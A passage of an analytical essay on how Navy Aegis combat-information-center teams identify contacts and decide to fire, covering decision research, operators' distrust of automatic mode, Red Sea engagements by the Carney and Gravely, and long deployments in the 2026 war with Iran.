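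In another chess study, cutting the time per move from 2.6 minutes to six seconds raised the blunder rate of weaker tournament players from 11 to 25 percent but barely changed the experts' rate. If the same holds in CIC, a TAO's experience matters most when time is shortest. But a TAO, unlike a chess player, may not see the whole situation correctly. A friendly jet with a failed transponder can closely match the features of a threat. The officer then needs a story that explains the missing reply.

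The high share of recognized actions also depends on what counts as a decision. Klein counts an action as a decision if someone with less experience might have chosen differently, even if the officer never considered an alternative. The officers were also reconstructing their reasoning afterward and could easily have forgotten an option they dropped in a second or two.

Morrison and colleagues add that commanders in this research took 94 percent of their actions from tactics based on the rules of engagement. Much of what they would do had therefore been decided before the encounter, so a mistake is most likely to matter on the first question, what the track is.

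Klein cites an experiment by Driskell, Salas and Hall in which experienced Navy officers did worse after training to scan every relevant item systematically than when they looked only at what they needed. Asking officers a single pointed question before they act is probably a better safeguard than giving them a long checklist.

### The captain's decision and distrust of automatic mode

Combat systems operators told Montgomery in 2019 that a human, specifically the commanding officer, should always decide whether to use lethal force. They accepted that captains delegate some responsibilities to TAOs, but they saw this decision as part of command itself.

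That norm is stricter than the Navy's written rules, under which a captain may authorize the TAO to fire. The difference hardly matters with a slow aircraft, because the TAO has time to call the captain. Against a fast missile, a TAO who has the authority but feels the captain should decide could waste the few seconds available.

The operators also distrusted Aegis in automatic mode. They did not fully understand how doctrine statements interact, so they could not foresee what the system would do. They also knew that a radar can show contacts that don't exist and miss ones that do, especially near a coast or in turbulent air. A crew could better predict the system's behavior by running its whole set of statements against recorded tracks before activating them, but that would not get rid of false radar contacts.

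It is hard to say how common these views are, because Montgomery refers to interviews but names only one interviewee in support, Commander Joe McGettigan. McGettigan had taught air defense at the Navy's school for surface warfare officers, where he would have heard many officers' opinions, and had served as combat systems officer on an Aegis destroyer.

Montgomery suspects that the radar's error rate, which is classified, is high enough to explain the distrust. This inference is weak because people can misjudge a machine's reliability, as the students in Skitka's experiment did. Montgomery disagrees with the operators' preference for a human backstop, arguing that relying on one becomes more dangerous as supersonic missiles spread.

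### Nine to 20 seconds aboard the Carney

Combat in the Red Sea soon tested that argument. On 19 October 2023, the destroyer Carney shot down 15 drones and four land-attack cruise missiles fired by Houthi forces in Yemen over ten hours, according to Task & Purpose's *Sailors on USS Carney recall tense night of combat in fierce Red Sea fight*. The ship went on to fight 51 engagements in six months.

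The Houthis also fired anti-ship ballistic missiles, which no one had used in combat before. The Carney's captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, said of these encounters, "From start to finish, it's anywhere from nine to 20 seconds." Military Times' *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment* (2024) presents this as the time the crew had to decide whether and how to respond. Robertson may have meant the whole encounter, in which case the crew had less time to decide.

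The invented team in the earlier examples needed 23 seconds to approve a shot, which would be too slow even for Robertson's longest case. A real crew has to be faster. Robertson mentions pre-planned responses, which settle much of the decision in advance. He also said the ship needed "100% confidence" in its TAOs, watch teams and systems. This suggests that TAOs sometimes fired without waiting for him, even if Montgomery's interviewees thought they should wait. A Navy photograph shows Robertson in CIC during the fight on 19 October, but he could not have stayed there for six months.

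His published remarks do not establish who ordered any particular shot or whether Aegis was ever in automatic mode. He said the systems were doing "exactly what we've designed them to do", which would be true in either mode. The Navy has good reason to keep such details secret, since an attacker could exploit them, but without them outsiders cannot use the Carney's record as evidence for or against automatic engagement.

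The crew also had help from ashore. Janes, a defense publisher, reports that Robertson credited a network of technicians and tactics instructors with supporting the ship's use of Aegis. They could not help during a 20-second engagement, but they could help the crew adapt between attacks, so part of the CIC team's work now happens outside the ship.

Fifty-one engagements without a publicly known mistake is an impressive record, but even if all 51 were correct and independent of each other, the true error rate could still be almost 6 percent. The count also leaves out the contacts the crew decided not to engage, which would show how often the crew came close to firing on something harmless.

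The Navy later released comments from several of the Carney's junior sailors. Justin Parker, a petty officer who maintained the SPY radar, was in the sleeping quarters when the loudspeaker announced "clear the weatherdecks", an order to leave the open decks. He had never heard the order before and wondered what it meant, then heard missiles leaving the ship. Charles Currie, a gunner's mate, recalled that the crew "had only trained to it". They are among the few junior sailors the public has heard from, and neither describes identifying a contact or questioning an order in CIC.

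### The Gravely's last line of defense

On 30 January 2024, a Houthi cruise missile came within a nautical mile of the destroyer Gravely before the ship's Phalanx close-in gun destroyed it (Ziezulewicz, 2024, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely on Tuesday*). The ship's longer-range defenses had either missed the missile or not engaged it.

A missile flying at 600 knots covers the last mile in six seconds, which may be too little time for even an aggressive decision-maker to react. Someone on the Gravely had therefore almost certainly prepared the gun earlier, either by switching it to automatic or by having an operator ready at the console. The Navy does not appear to have said which of these happened or who gave the order.

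The Gravely's Phalanx was ready in time, unlike the Stark's, which stayed on standby. That supports keeping the gun ready when missiles are likely, but it doesn't show how a crew should set the gun when friendly helicopters are landing.

### Drones, clutter and swapped tracks

Fast missiles are recognizable as missiles. A serving surface warfare officer told Ziezulewicz, in interviews published in January 2025, that drones were harder to identify because they "just act like airplanes", which can be friendly or hostile.

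A former destroyer captain said that if an unknown track was at 10,000 feet and flying toward the carrier at 340 knots, he would first think it was an F-18 and expect other systems to confirm it soon. This is the feature matching that Kaempf and colleagues found. If a drone appears in the same direction and at the same distance but lower, people or computers can "swap tracks", confusing one object with the other. The captain's rule also becomes less reliable as a jet descends to land, and the jet that the Gettysburg shot down was at 2,000 feet.

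Crews guard against this with what he called a "hook and look", in which they select the track, check its data and query it again. The check is simple, but a crowded sky requires many of them. If each check takes ten seconds, an operator needs two and a half minutes to check 15 aircraft once, and a 600-knot missile flies 25 nautical miles in that time.

Radar clutter causes the opposite mistake. The former captain said that crews regularly see "leaders", long lines on the display that look like something racing toward the ship at 780 knots and then vanish. Airborne sand makes the clutter worse, and the crew has to tune the system for the exact place and weather. He warned that a crew used to removing clutter from the display could remove a real missile. Distrusting the radar, as Montgomery's interviewees did, may therefore protect an airliner from a false alarm but also let a real missile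 through.

He also said ships' systems regularly go down and called it "lucky" that no Navy ship had been hit. Bradley Martin, a retired surface warfare officer, was more positive. He said ships had fought far more engagements in a year than the Navy had in the previous 50, and that they were "by and large handling those correctly". Both views can be right, since a crew can perform well with very little margin, as the Gravely's did.

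The former captain was watching the Red Sea from afar, and the officer who described the drones said he did not envy the crews there. Ziezulewicz granted both anonymity. The people who speak most freely about mistakes seem not to have been in the fight. Those who were, like Robertson, mostly speak at Navy press events.

### Long deployments and the war with Iran

Aegis crews fought for longer in the 2026 war with Iran. Hlad (2026) reports in *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home* that the destroyer Frank E. Petersen Jr. spent 40 days in combat and warded off scores of Iranian missiles and drones. Bahtic (2026) reports in *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* that the Spruance, a destroyer in the same strike group, shot down 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles.

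The Petersen was the air and missile defense commander for the Abraham Lincoln strike group. Seapower Magazine's *USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. returns to Hawaii from 10-month deployment* (2026), a Navy press release, lists three destroyers in the group and no cruiser. A destroyer therefore did in wartime the job that Enos and others had associated with cruisers. The Petersen's commanding officer, Casey Mahon, was a captain, an arrangement Enos had considered for some destroyers. It would be valuable to know whether Mahon could fight the ship and direct the group's defense at the same time, or whether the smaller CIC caused problems.

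The release does not describe a single engagement, though it gives the fuel the ship transferred almost to the gallon and quotes Mahon's praise for the crew's "attention to detail". The Navy does not appear to have published an unclassified study of how CIC teams performed in the war. Readers would learn more from an account of a confused watch or a shot that someone stopped in time than from another count of successes, but such an account would also embarrass the ship and might reveal tactics.

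Fatigue is easier to infer from deployment conditions than to measure. The Petersen's deployment lasted 300 days. The carrier Gerald R. Ford and two destroyers came home in May after 11 months, the longest deployment since the Vietnam War, according to PBS's *USS Gerald R. Ford returns home after long mission supporting Iran war* (2026). After an earlier deployment, another Petersen captain said the crew "did not have many port visits or downtime", according to U.S. Pacific Fleet.

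The serving officer who spoke to Ziezulewicz said that a CIC team in the Red Sea works under high stress from the day it enters the area until it leaves. Staying alert for months presumably depends heavily on the watch rotation, but none of these officers says how long the watches were or how much the watchstanders slept.

Nieberg (2026), in *USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. comes home after 10 months at sea*, describes press reports and congressional inquiries about living conditions and mental health among sailors on the carrier Lincoln. These are only indirect evidence about destroyer watch teams. The article also reports that Navy officials have told families to expect longer deployments, so living conditions and mental health on those teams will remain an important question.

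### Scripted exercises

Captains who have been in combat generally praise their training. Robertson said the Carney's experience "validates the training" and that he would change nothing, except perhaps to add practice rescuing merchant crews. The captain of the Stockdale, a destroyer that later fought off Houthi drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles, also credited training, according to U.S. Pacific Fleet.

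Critics had expected worse. In *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight*, a 2018 series for CIMSEC, the analyst Dmitry Filipoff argued that the Navy scripted its exercises heavily, practiced one kind of warfare at a time and usually had the opposing side lose. Timberlake criticized Navy publications in similar terms in 2021.

In the Red Sea, crews with that training defeated a weapon that no one had faced before, which counts against the strongest version of this criticism. But scripted exercises should prepare crews well for missiles from Yemen, which are clearly hostile once the crew detects them. The same exercises prepare crews less well for a contact that could be a drone or a returning jet, because a team that knows the exercise is about shooting down attackers gets little practice at deciding not to shoot.

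Crew turnover reduces the benefit of even good exercises. A watch team may train together for months, but some members move to new assignments before the ship deploys. The former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that it is "a miracle" if the same team goes through basic training, advanced training and deployment together. Robertson, by contrast, named his crew's cohesion as a major reason for its success. If he is right, the Navy could gain a good deal by keeping watch teams together through deployment.

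A better exercise would include friendly aircraft returning during an attack and an identification system that fails without warning. Instructors could then count the friendly aircraft a team fires on as well as the missiles it misses. Combat reports are rarely enough for that comparison, because the Navy announces the drones its ships shoot down but not the aircraft they nearly shot down by mistake.
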